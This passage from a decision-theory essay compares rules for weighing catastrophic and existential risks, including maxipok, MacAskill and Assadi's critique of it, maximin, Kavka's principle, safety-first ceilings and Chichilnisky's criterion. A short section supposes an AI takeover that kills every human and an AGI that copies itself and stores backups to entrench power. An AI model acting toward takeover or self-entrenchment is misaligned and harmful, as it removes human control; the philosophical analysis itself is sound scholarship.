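In the ten-century example, the expected number of non-terminal catastrophes is 5 − 4.5q, and the expected number of centuries survived is 10 − 9q. The rate is therefore 0.5 per century for any q. Extinction no longer improves the score, but it doesn't worsen it either, so the rule is indifferent between certain survival and certain extinction after one century.

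The European Medicines Agency raises the same objection in the medical case. If every patient on one treatment lives one year and has three hospital admissions, and every patient on another lives two years and has six, both treatments have a rate of three admissions a year, but it would be hard to justify the first to patients.

Counting extinction itself as a catastrophe partly solves the problem. The rate then rises from 0.51 to 0.59 per century as q rises from 10% to 50%. The increase is larger, from 0.6 to 1.0, if we calculate a separate rate for each possible future and average those rates by probability, because futures that end early then count as much as equally probable long ones. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that dividing one average by another loses any information about whether the patients with the most events also die soonest. Averaging the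 separate rates preserves some of that information.

Even when we count only non-terminal catastrophes, extinction leaves the rate unchanged only if the danger stays constant. *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* (2026) makes the same point about medical trials, where a while-alive comparison is fair only if the underlying event rate is constant over time. Suppose the chance of a non-terminal catastrophe is 10% in the first century and 50% in each later century. Raising q from 10% to 50% then lowers the rate from 0.46 to 0.43, because extinction removes the more dangerous centuries, so the rule again favours extinction.

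Differences between patients can have a similar effect. The European Medicines Agency examined simulations of a treatment that cut every patient's rate of hospital admission by 30%. The reduction in admissions per year alive across the whole group was about 22% when the treatment also lowered the rate of cardiovascular death by a fifth, and 31% when it raised that rate by a quarter. A treatment can seem better at preventing admissions when it causes more deaths, because patients with many admissions also tend to die early, and keeping them alive gives them time to have more. In the same way, an act that ended the most disaster-prone futures early could lower the number of catastrophes per century survived.

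### Ranking terminal risk first

A third repair is to choose the act with the lowest probability of a terminal catastrophe and to compare expected numbers of non-terminal catastrophes only when those probabilities are equal. In the ten-century example, this rule ranks an act with a 10% risk of extinction above one with a 50% risk, whatever happens in the other centuries.

But two acts will rarely have exactly the same terminal risk, so the number of non-terminal catastrophes will almost never affect the decision. Someone following the rule would accept a thousand extra famines to reduce the probability of extinction from 10% to 9.9999%. Except in a tie, a famine would matter only if it added to terminal risk, for example by leading to a permanent collapse of civilisation.

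The win ratio, a medical method, applies a ranking of outcomes to pairs of patients instead. It compares each patient who received the treatment with each who did not, starting with the most important outcome. In the atrial fibrillation trial, Duoerkongjiang and colleagues compared the time to cardiovascular death first and the number of strokes second. If neither patient had died, the number of strokes could settle the comparison, so the less important outcomes had a real influence on the result.

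We could compare possible futures in the same way. Suppose act X carries a 10% risk of extinction and leads to ten famines if humanity survives, while act Y carries a 10.1% risk of extinction and leads to no famines. A rule that ranks terminal risk first selects X. But if we draw one future at random from each act, humanity survives in both about 81% of the time, and Y's future is then better because it has no famines. Y's future is also better in the 9.0% of pairs where only Y avoids extinction, which brings its total to about 90%. X's future is better only in the 9.1% of pairs where X alone avoids extinction. The result would be the same if X led to one famine instead of ten, or if extinction were a million times as bad, because the method counts which future is better and not by how much.

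European drug regulators also allow for less important outcomes without weighing them directly against deaths. The European Medicines Agency can approve a heart failure drug that prevents hospital admissions but not deaths, if the evidence is reassuring enough that the drug does not raise mortality to a relevant degree. In a 6,800-patient trial of the heart drug digoxin, 26.8% of those taking it went to hospital for heart failure, compared with 34.7% of those taking a placebo. Digoxin had no clear effect on deaths, and the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 7%.

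A similar rule for catastrophes would limit how much an act may add to terminal risk. Among the acts within the limit, it would choose the one with the fewest expected non-terminal catastrophes in the futures where humanity survives. It would rule out an act that raises extinction risk from 10% to 50%, but would let famine prevention decide between acts with almost equal extinction risks. Someone would have to set the limit, and it would have to apply to a series of decisions as a whole, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

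## When expected utility favours the probability rule

Someone who maximises expected utility may end up following the probability rule, the count rule or neither, depending on how bad each possible number of catastrophes would be. A loss function assigns a badness to each number. Write L(n) for the loss from n catastrophes, and set L(0) to zero. The expected loss of an act is then

L(1) × P(N=1) + L(2) × P(N=2) + L(3) × P(N=3) + …

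If the available acts differ only in this loss, the act with the lowest expected loss has the highest expected utility.

If every catastrophe adds the same loss c, then L(n) = cn and the expected loss is c × E[N], so minimising it gives the count rule. If the first catastrophe causes a loss of c and later ones add nothing, the expected loss is c × P(N≥1), and minimising it gives the probability rule.

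Other loss functions fall between the two. If the first catastrophe costs 1 and each later one costs s, the expected loss is

P(N≥1) + s × (E[N] − P(N≥1))

This equals P(N≥1) when s is 0 and E[N] when s is 1. Act A has a 1% chance of causing ten catastrophes at once, while act B has ten independent 0.8% risks of one catastrophe each. The expected loss is 0.01 + 0.09s for A and about 0.077 + 0.003s for B, so A is better when s is below about 0.77. Someone who thinks each later catastrophe would be half as bad as the first should therefore choose A, which is also the choice under the probability rule.

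Loss can also rise faster than the number of catastrophes. A second failed harvest may kill far more people than the first if the first has emptied the granaries. A simple example is L(n) = n², under which the second catastrophe adds 3 to the loss and the third adds 5. The table applies this function to A and B, and to a version of A with a lower probability.

| | A: 1% chance of ten | A with a 0.6% chance of ten | B: ten separate 0.8% risks |
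|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one | 1% | 0.6% | 7.7% |
| Expected number | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Expected squared loss | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.086 |

Minimising squared loss is a different rule from both the probability rule and the count rule. Here it gives the same choice as the count rule, since squared loss makes A nearly twelve times as bad as B. But if A's probability falls to 0.6%, A is better under both rules, while squared loss still makes it seven times as bad as B.

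The probability rule gives no weight to any catastrophe after the first. Suppose a government could buy a second grain reserve, which it would need only if a famine had already emptied the first. The rule assigns the second reserve no value, however cheap it is and however likely two famines are. After one famine, the government would presumably restart its count, and the rule would then favour buying the reserve, perhaps at a much higher price. The government could have foreseen this at the start, so the rule is a poor guide to planning for disasters that recur.

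This objection does not apply to terminal catastrophes. The probability of a second one is zero, so L(2) and all later terms drop out of the sum. The probability rule then follows from any loss function that makes one terminal catastrophe worse than none.

### When only survival matters

Acts usually affect more than the chance of a terminal catastrophe. Let P be the survival probability under some act, V the average value of the future if no terminal catastrophe happens, and D the average value if one does. The expected value of the act is

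P × V + (1 − P) × D = D + P × (V − D)

If V and D are the same for every available act, and V is greater than D, the act with the highest expected value is the one with the highest survival probability. Maximising expected value then amounts to minimising the probability of terminal catastrophe. For this to hold at least approximately, three conditions have to be met:

- Terminal outcomes are about equally bad, whatever causes them and whenever they come.
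- The act does not change the value of the future given survival.
- Losses from non-terminal catastrophes are negligible compared with the loss from a terminal one.

The first condition can fail when acts risk extinction at different times. Suppose civilisation would last ten centuries at most, each worth 1. Act X carries a 10% chance of extinction after one century, and act Y a 20% chance of extinction after nine. The expected value of X is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, and that of Y is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, so Y is better even though it makes extinction twice as likely.

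With a much longer future, timing hardly matters. If civilisation could last another billion years after the ten centuries, at the same value per century, X would be better by about a million centuries' worth of value. Ordinary disasters would also matter less by comparison. A catastrophe that halved the value of one century would remove half a century's worth of value, unless it did lasting damage, whereas one extra percentage point of survival probability would add about 100,000 centuries' worth.

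These comparisons include the value of future lives. If only the harm to people alive at the time matters, a pandemic that killed half the population might be about half as bad as extinction, and the third condition would fail.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's maxipok applies the probability rule to existential catastrophes instead of terminal ones. Maxipok is short for maximising the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom thinks such a catastrophe would be so bad that reducing its probability should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole.

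He calls the rule "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are clearly moral objectives other than preventing global disaster. He values it mainly for setting priorities. Existential risks don't yet cause anyone to suffer, so reducing them is less emotionally rewarding than other good works. He worries that people will spread their efforts over projects that feel good but achieve less.

Bostrom describes maxipok as "a kind of satisficing rule". A satisficer looks for an outcome that is good enough, and maxipok counts every okay outcome as good enough. He contrasts it with maximin, which selects the act with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can eliminate existential risk. A change in the vacuum state of space, set off in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, could reach us at any moment. The worst case is therefore imminent extinction whatever we do, so under maximin we should do whatever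 is most enjoyable on that assumption. Maxipok avoids this result because it depends on how likely the worst case is.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against maxipok. They accept for the sake of argument that the long-term effects of our most important decisions matter most, but they deny that reducing existential risk is the only good way to improve the long-term future.

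To separate the two kinds of improvement, they compare an act x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. Let P_x be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe given x, and K_x the expected value of the future given x and no such catastrophe. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. The gain in expected value from x is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

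The first term is the act's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The formula measures value relative to existential catastrophe and has no term for making a catastrophe less bad, so it relies on the assumption that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad.

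MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the conflict with a case called Strong World Government. In it, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently tighten authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

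If the future without a world government is worth 1 given survival, its expected value is 0.99. With a world government, survival is certain but worth only 0.95. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. Maxipok nevertheless recommends the world government.

Forming the government would be worthwhile only if it lowered the value of the future by less than 1%. Maxipok allows a much larger loss, as long as the loss is not itself an existential catastrophe. If the threshold is half the value of the future, maxipok recommends forming the government for any loss up to 50%. Above that, the government would be an existential catastrophe, and maxipok would correctly reject it.

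MacAskill and Assadi think such choices are plausible because some values, institutions or distributions of power could become effectively permanent this century, which they call "lock-in". We might influence when this happens, for example by putting expiry dates on treaties about space resources or by delaying the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. We might also influence what becomes permanent, for example by keeping power over AGI spread among several countries and companies.

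### Maxipok and Dichotomy made precise

Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi develop this remark into a claim they call Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe is almost certain to be close to either zero or some high value, and no act can move the future outside these two clusters.

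Their precise version of Maxipok applies to the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future. They take Maxipok to imply that any act that is near-best overall in such a decision is also close to near-best in existential impact. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%.

Dichotomy leads to Maxipok if we add two assumptions, which they do not challenge. The first is that we can make a meaningful difference to the probability of the bad cluster. The second is that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters.

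How small the differences within each cluster need to be depends on how much we can change the probability of catastrophe. Suppose bad futures are worth 0 and good ones between 99 and 100. Even with clusters this far apart, reducing existential risk by one percentage point gains about 1, which is about as much as moving a future that is almost certain to be good from the bottom of its cluster to the top. If we can reduce existential risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, that move within the cluster gains about ten times as much as the reduction in risk.

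### Convergence

Bostrom once suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this idea to gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might inevitably go on to achieve 90% of it, while a worse one might drift towards zero.

They reply that a civilisation can survive without improving. An immortal dictator might discover what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. Without a dictator, people could still act on self-interest or a mistaken ideology, or be constrained by earlier decisions. Social evolution might push every society in the same direction, but future people would probably understand such pressures well enough to resist them together.

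A more economic argument for convergence is that in a very rich future, even people with weak moral motives could spend nearly all their resources on moral causes. Each further unit of spending on ourselves tends to bring less benefit than the last, whereas the appeal of spending on moral causes may hardly diminish. Suppose someone's utility is ln(x) + y/1,000, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral causes. Another unit of x adds about 1/x, which is more than 1/1,000 until x reaches 1,000. So this person gives nothing away if they have 500, but if they have a million, they keep 1,000 and give away 999,000.

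MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, may not fade with wealth. Others may fade for each person but not for society, because if many people want to be the richest, they can compete without limit. Those who do spend their fortunes on moral causes may be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill the cosmos with temples to their god.

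A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the two authors' Effective Altruism Forum summary of their paper, defended convergence without assuming that people will find the right answer. People who want to do whatever is morally best, whatever that turns out to be, could pool their evidence and arrive at similar moral beliefs. They would then create similar futures, even if the beliefs were false. If every surviving civilisation ended up equally mediocre, the chance of survival would be the main thing left to influence. But this outcome requires most resources to belong to people with that motive. As the commenter acknowledged, pooling evidence would not reconcile someone who wants to help chickens with someone who wants to help cows. It also would not affect a dictator who refused to listen.

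### Bounded value

Dichotomy might also hold if there is a limit to how good the future can be and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi consider views on which the value of an outcome is f(W), where W is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives and f increases with W but never exceeds some maximum. One example is tanh, which reaches 99.5% of its maximum when W is 3, so multiplying the population by a hundred at that point would add less than half a percentage point.

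Imagine a hundred billion people living at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free, at peace and with nature restored. Few of us would give up a guarantee of this society for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That common intuition offers some support for the view that no possible future is a thousand times as good as this society.

However, the limit has to lie within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the world is not already close to it, or survival would add little value. The view also makes the best act today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, because their wellbeing is part of W. If the universe already contains a vast amount of wellbeing, anything humanity does changes W by a relatively tiny amount, and the value curve is almost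 straight over so small a change. Twice as much human wellbeing would then add about twice as much value, so good futures would not all have similar value.

Bad futures are a further difficulty. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Making this future ten times as large seems to make it many times worse, perhaps ten times, and a still worse future is always possible. If goodness has a limit and badness does not, the values of surviving civilisations could range from good to unimaginably bad without clustering anywhere in between.

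Survival might be bad in expectation. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, and one happy solar system would already be close to the upper limit on how good a future can be. A future in which all those systems were used to produce suffering could therefore be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. If the probability of such a future is above 1 in 10^22, the expected value of survival is negative. V then does not exceed D, and minimising the probability of extinction is the wrong goal.

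The commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that the far future would contain many lives worse than nothing, because people who preferred not to go on living could choose not to. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone inflicts as a threat. That exception is enough for the problem to remain, because even a very small probability can exceed 1 in 10^22.

### Extreme differences in the best uses of resources

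Even without convergence or a limit on value, futures might be close to all or nothing if the best way of using resources is far better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure from a given amount of energy. A civilisation that didn't make valorium would achieve almost no value compared with one that did. In their precise version of this view, the near-best uses must on average be more than a thousand times as good as the other positive uses that future people are likely to choose.

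The relevant comparison is between the best use of matter and the uses people are likely to choose. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless therefore doesn't support the view. Most arrangements aren't working cars either, yet car manufacturers reliably make working cars.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that feelings may not reach such extremes.

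MacAskill and Assadi also propose a test. You can choose either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. Preferring the guarantee implies that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as your own best moments. But humans did not evolve to be happy, so beings very different from us might have experiences better than any we can imagine. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the extreme view.

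### Divided resources

Different groups could control different parts of the universe and use them differently. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this undermines Dichotomy even if valorium is vastly better than any other use of resources. If the groups that make valorium control 30% of all resources, the future has about 30% of the greatest possible value, and any other share is possible too.

Suppose the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe is 90% and valorium's makers would control 30% of resources, so that survival is worth 30 out of 100. Raising that probability by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 to expected utility. Raising the makers' share by one percentage point adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, three times as much, and leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged.

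The commenter on *Against Maxipok* replied that division among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy, because good and bad results would average out. If a million independent groups each had a 30% chance of making valorium, almost every surviving future would have very close to 30% of the possible value. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can change that percentage. Groups that settle space from Earth would share a history, and an early change to their common culture or laws might raise every group's chance from 30% to 31%, which averaging would not cancel.

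### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

Nobody can be sure that Dichotomy is true, and moderate confidence in it does not justify maxipok. In the Strong World Government example, forming the government gains 0.01 if Dichotomy is true, because the government then cannot lower the value of the future by 5%, and loses 0.04 if Dichotomy is false. With the same amount at stake either way, the government is worth forming only if the probability of Dichotomy is above 80%.

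The stakes may differ. If good futures would be worth a thousand times as much given Dichotomy, a probability of 0.4% would be enough. MacAskill and Assadi consider this reply and find it weak. It requires a common scale for comparing moral theories, and philosophers do not agree on one. If we give every theory the same gap between the best possible future and a worthless one, no theory has higher stakes in this sense. If we instead assume that some small harm, such as stubbing a toe, is equally bad on every theory, then views on which the best uses of resources are extremely good do have much higher stakes.

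But the second method would also require us to consider theories on which the best uses are 100,000 times or ten billion times as good as ordinary ones, not just a thousand times. Unless our confidence in these theories falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme ones dominate the calculation, and the expected value of the best future may not be finite.

### Whether other changes last

Maxipok can also be defended without Dichotomy, on the grounds that the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values may all fade over millions of years, so that only existential catastrophes affect the long-term future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this view supports a narrower rule than maxipok. If even a worldwide tyranny would eventually fade, only the extinction of civilisation is permanent, and we should maximise the probability that civilisation survives. They add that an AI takeover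 might kill every human and still leave a civilisation of human origin, so the narrower rule would give no priority to preventing such a takeover.

They also think the chance that some institution or distribution of power becomes permanent this century is at least as high as the chance of extinction. An AGI assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and check its goals against earlier versions. The distances between stars might make each star system so easy to defend that its first owners keep it indefinitely. Shorter-lived events could matter by leading to one of these outcomes. For example, a dictator who is secure for ten years might use them to gain another twenty and develop AGI in that time.

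The commenter on *Against Maxipok* was less sure that an AGI's values would stay fixed. It would keep learning, and new evidence could change how it pursued its goals and even what the concepts in those goals meant. It might also have reason to act randomly at times, which would give its subjects chances to escape.

Any steady chance of escape makes a large difference over a long enough future. If a lock-in had a 0.1% chance of ending in each century, it would last 100,000 years on average, or 0.01% of a billion-year future. The world government's 5% loss would then shrink to 0.0005% of the value of the future, far less than the 1% it gains by preventing extinction. But we could reject the government without being sure that the loss would be permanent, because a 20% chance of permanence makes the expected loss 1%, which cancels the gain.

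### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In comments collected as *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objected to calling maxipok false. He argued that a rule of thumb is not true or false, and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. He suspected the real target was "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone trying to do the most good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. He has argued against that claim himself.

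He also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lasting changes that take us away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Those changes would therefore count as existential catastrophes. Suppose there are ten equally likely changes, of which nine destroy 95% of the value and one destroys 30%. The nine account for about 97% of the expected loss, so someone who follows maxipok misses little by ignoring the tenth. This defence works well for choosing which dangers to study, but less well when a measure against catastrophe would itself cause a moderate permanent loss, as in Strong World Government.

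MacAskill and Assadi recommend replacing maxipok with work on "grand challenges", which they define as events surrounded by decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include existential risks and matters such as the legal rights of digital beings. Cotton-Barratt replied that they had not shown that people pursuing these aims would do better than people following maxipok. He wanted practical guidance for finding better options, as well as an argument that such options exist, before giving up a rule of thumb.

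Another participant in the discussion of *Against Maxipok* thought maxipok was easier to coordinate around, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. *Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on long-term governance, offers a possible middle course of preparing the world for a good process of collective reflection while also reducing existential risk. It leaves the form of that process open because nobody yet knows what a good one would require.

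## Rules that give catastrophe special weight

Maxipok and the probability rule both judge acts by the chance of a catastrophe. Philosophers, economists and safety regulators have proposed other rules that give catastrophe special weight, often because they suspect that expected utility gives rare disasters too little. Some depend only on how bad a disaster could be, some only on how likely it is, and some on both, with extra weight for the worst cases. Several conflict with the probability rule, and one can favour an option with a higher risk of extinction.

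### Maximin

Maximin minimises the greatest possible loss and ignores probabilities. Suppose one policy is certain to cause a famine that kills ten million people, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction and otherwise harms nobody. Maximin selects the first policy, even though the second would cause only eight expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive.

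If every act might end in extinction, as Bostrom believes, maximin ranks an act with a 50% risk of extinction no lower than one with a 1% risk. We could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. But those outcomes also tie if a war might leave only a few thousand survivors under either act, and the comparison still leaves out probability.

Another repair is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 1%, a 0.9% risk of extinction would be ignored, while a 1.1% risk would override all other considerations.

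Maximin is easier to defend when someone knows what could happen but has no idea how likely any of it is. Such complete ignorance is unusual. Even without exact probabilities, we often know that one disaster is more likely than another.

### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for that situation in 1980. He considered a superpower deciding whether to keep nuclear weapons to deter its rival. Keeping them risked nuclear war, while giving them up risked domination by the rival, which Kavka considered a less severe but more likely disaster. Sinnott-Armstrong (1990), in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, also describes the choice as one between a small chance of the worse outcome and a larger chance of the milder one.

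Kavka argued that neither expected utility nor maximin suits the choice between nuclear deterrence and disarmament. Expected utility needs numbers for how likely and how bad each disaster is, and nobody had reliable ones. Maximin needs no numbers, but it would require disarmament whenever disarmament made nuclear war impossible, even if deterrence carried only a tiny risk of war and disarmament made domination almost certain. Sinnott-Armstrong likewise objects that considering only the best and worst cases ignores how likely they are.

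McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, quotes Kavka's alternative, the disaster avoidance principle. It applies when the chooser has "no reliable quantitative estimates of the relevant utilities and probabilities" but is confident about how these rank. The rational choice is then to "select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence", which is the probability rule restricted to such cases. Kavka thought the principle favoured deterrence because he judged war under deterrence less likely than domination under disarmament.

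McMahan replies that this comparison does not settle the matter, because each policy carries some risk of both disasters. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% risk of war and a 1% risk of domination, while disarmament carries no risk of war and a 5% risk of domination. If the two disasters cannot both happen, the probability of disaster is 3% under deterrence and 5% under disarmament. If the risks under deterrence were instead 4% and 2%, the four probabilities would keep the same order, but the probability of disaster under deterrence would be 6%, so the principle would favour disarmament. The order alone therefore does not show which policy has the lower total.

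Kavka's conclusion would follow if war under disarmament were at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubts this condition holds. He thinks large-scale nuclear war would be very unlikely if the United States had no nuclear weapons, and he notes that even firm supporters of deterrence feared the Soviet Union might coerce the United States into surrender.

McMahan also defends a rival to Kavka's principle. Under it, a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely is better even if it makes a much less bad outcome more likely, as long as the increase in probability is not significantly greater than the decrease and no other bad effects outweigh the benefit. Suppose disarmament lowers the risk of war from 4% to zero and raises the risk of domination from 0.5% to 5%. The total probability of disaster rises from 4.5% to 5%, so Kavka's principle favours deterrence, but McMahan's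 favours disarmament because the two changes are nearly equal and war is far worse. Maximising expected utility also favours disarmament here if war is more than 1.125 times as bad as domination.

The disagreement matters most when one of the disasters might cause human extinction. Kavka's principle gives war and domination equal weight, but McMahan thinks ensuring that future generations exist is of the utmost importance. Nuclear war could lead to extinction, and although he acknowledges that most scientists thought this unlikely, he argues that a large war would still greatly reduce the number of future people and the quality of their lives.

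A defender of the principle could answer that it applies only when we can rank the disasters but not measure how bad they are. Anyone confident that extinction is vastly worse than domination knows more than a ranking, so the principle does not apply. This answer avoids the objection, but the principle then no longer covers most choices between a terminal risk and a recoverable disaster. The objection also disappears if all the disasters are terminal and about equally bad, but in that case the principle adds nothing to the probability rule.

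### Safety-first rules and probability ceilings

A safety-first rule sets a threshold t for losses and minimises the probability of exceeding it, P(loss > t). The probability rule is a safety-first rule with t just below the loss from one catastrophe. A probability ceiling instead rejects any act for which P(loss > t) is above some limit, and leaves the choice among the remaining acts to another rule.

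Safety-first rules ignore how far a loss exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one million deaths. Act X has a 1% chance of killing two million people, and act Y has a 0.9% chance of killing all eight billion people. A safety-first rule selects Y, although X causes 20,000 expected deaths and Y causes 72 million. We could avoid this problem by raising the threshold until only extinction exceeds it, so that the rule minimises the probability of extinction. But the rule would then treat two million deaths as no worse than none.

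Regulators can reduce this problem by setting many ceilings at once. Rheinberger and Treich describe how several European countries do this with a line on a graph that shows, for each number of deaths d, the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least d people. This frequency is usually proportional to 1/d^γ, where the regulator chooses γ. Suppose accidents that kill at least ten people are allowed once in 1,000 years. Accidents that kill at least 100 are then allowed once in 10,000 years if γ is 1, or once in 100,000 years if γ is 2. A value above 1 therefore makes the rule stricter about large accidents than their death tolls alone would justify.

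Extending such a line to extinction sets a standard that is almost impossible to meet. Even with γ equal to 1, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about one chance in 800 billion each year. Suppose an asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hits the Earth once in 100 million years, and only one such impact in a thousand would kill everyone. The annual risk would be one in 100 billion, eight times the limit. Without a way to deflect asteroids, every policy would exceed the limit. The regulator could instead limit only the risk that a policy adds, which would at least let the rule distinguish between policies.

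In practice, regulators first reject options that exceed the limit and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis. A limit rules out an option that slightly exceeds it, however large the benefits, but allows one that falls just below.

They also describe a smoother criterion, which limits the expected value of d^γ instead of separate probabilities. With γ equal to 2, act Y scores about 14 million times as badly as act X, because the size of the disaster now counts as well as its probability. However, the single limit still needs a justification.

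### Chichilnisky's criterion

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky argues that the fault lies in expected utility itself. Chichilnisky (2009), in *Catastrophic risks*, defines a ranking as insensitive to rare events if it meets the following condition. Whenever the ranking places option x above option y, there is some probability ε, greater than zero, such that x stays above y however we change their outcomes in states with a total probability below ε. Expected utility meets this condition, and she concludes that it neglects rare events "no matter how catastrophic they may be". She proposes three axioms for a better ranking:

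- It is sensitive to rare events.
- It is sensitive to frequent events.
- It is continuous and linear.

Expected utility satisfies the second and third axioms but not the first. Continuity means that options close to each other receive similar scores. The classical theory measures the distance between two options by an average of their differences across states. Chichilnisky instead uses the largest difference in any state, ignoring states of probability zero, and calls this measure the "topology of fear". In support, she cites brain research by Joseph LeDoux, which found that fear often produces extreme, simplified responses such as fight or flight. This is evidence about how frightened people choose, but it does not show that they choose well.

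She proves that any ranking that satisfies her axioms has the form

score(x) = v × EU(x) + (1 − v) × R(x)

where v lies strictly between 0 and 1, EU(x) is ordinary expected utility, and R(x) depends only on utilities in events of arbitrarily small probability. One example of R, suitable for a catastrophe in the distant future, is a long-run average, which no finite period can affect. When there are no catastrophic events, the criterion gives the same ranking as expected utility.

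In *Asteroids*, Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) apply the idea to global warming and to asteroid collisions that could cause human extinction. Their expected value calculations suggest that nobody will act to avoid extinction, which they find counterintuitive. They consider the new criterion's results more plausible, and show that following it is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a restriction on the worst outcome in a catastrophe.

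However, ordinary expected utility already responds to rare disasters if the losses are large enough. The mathematical result is weaker than it sounds, because ε depends on the two options and on how bad outcomes can be. Suppose utilities run from zero to one million, and x is better than y by one unit of expected utility. Changing the outcomes in states with a total probability below 1 in 2 million alters each option's expected utility by less than half a unit, so x remains better. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the full million would lower x's expected utility by 1,000 units and reverse the ranking. Broome makes the same point with his fire extinguisher, which is worth buying because of an event that will probably never happen.

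The proof also relies on a limit to how bad an outcome can be. If utility has no lower limit, then however small ε is, a large enough loss can reverse the ranking. Expected utility is then sensitive to rare events by Chichilnisky's own definition.

Whether expected value justifies action against asteroids therefore depends on how much we value survival. Rheinberger and Treich report that Posner put the benefit of preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, by valuing each of 12 billion lives at $28 million. At that figure, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $336 billion. Posner used a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, and others consider even his total much too low.

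Chichilnisky could reply that if utility does have a lower limit, only her first axiom guarantees that arbitrarily unlikely disasters can still affect a decision. But someone must choose the term R, and the axioms do not determine which rare events it should depend on. She notes that in the most general cases, constructing such a term depends on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain mathematical objects exist without showing how to build them. The restriction on the worst outcome shares maximin's difficulty. If every act might end in extinction, a restriction that forbids any risk of extinction excludes every act, and one that permits such a risk does not help us choose between acts with different risks.

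### Catastrophe aversion

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for many small accidents over one large accident with the same expected number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich define it more generally as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. The opposite preference is catastrophe acceptance, and indifference is catastrophe neutrality.

The President and Vice President of the United States travel on separate planes so that one crash cannot kill both. Suppose each plane has a 1% chance of crashing, independently of the other, and a crash kills everyone on board.

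| | Same plane | Separate planes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths of the two leaders | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability that at least one dies | 1% | 1.99% |
| Probability that both die | 1% | 0.01% |

Someone who wants to minimise the probability of any death should put a group of travellers on the same plane, while catastrophe aversion favours separate planes. The economist Thomas Schelling argued for flying together using the example of a family of four who must choose among four planes, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. If they travel separately, exactly one will die and the others will grieve. If they travel together, each has the same chance of survival, but almost nobody will be left to grieve.

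The same conflict arises when we count catastrophes instead of deaths. The probability rule gives no weight to catastrophes after the first, so it favours acts that concentrate catastrophes in the same outcomes. If two acts have the same expected number of catastrophes, the act with the more spread-out distribution usually has a lower probability of at least one catastrophe, and never a higher one. The probability rule is therefore an extreme form of catastrophe acceptance. The count rule is catastrophe neutral, and squared loss is catastrophe averse.

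If all catastrophes are terminal, at most one can happen, so the conflict disappears. But when disasters are measured in deaths, extinction is the most concentrated one possible. Catastrophe aversion therefore gives extinction extra weight, even though this aversion conflicts with the probability rule on disasters that recur.

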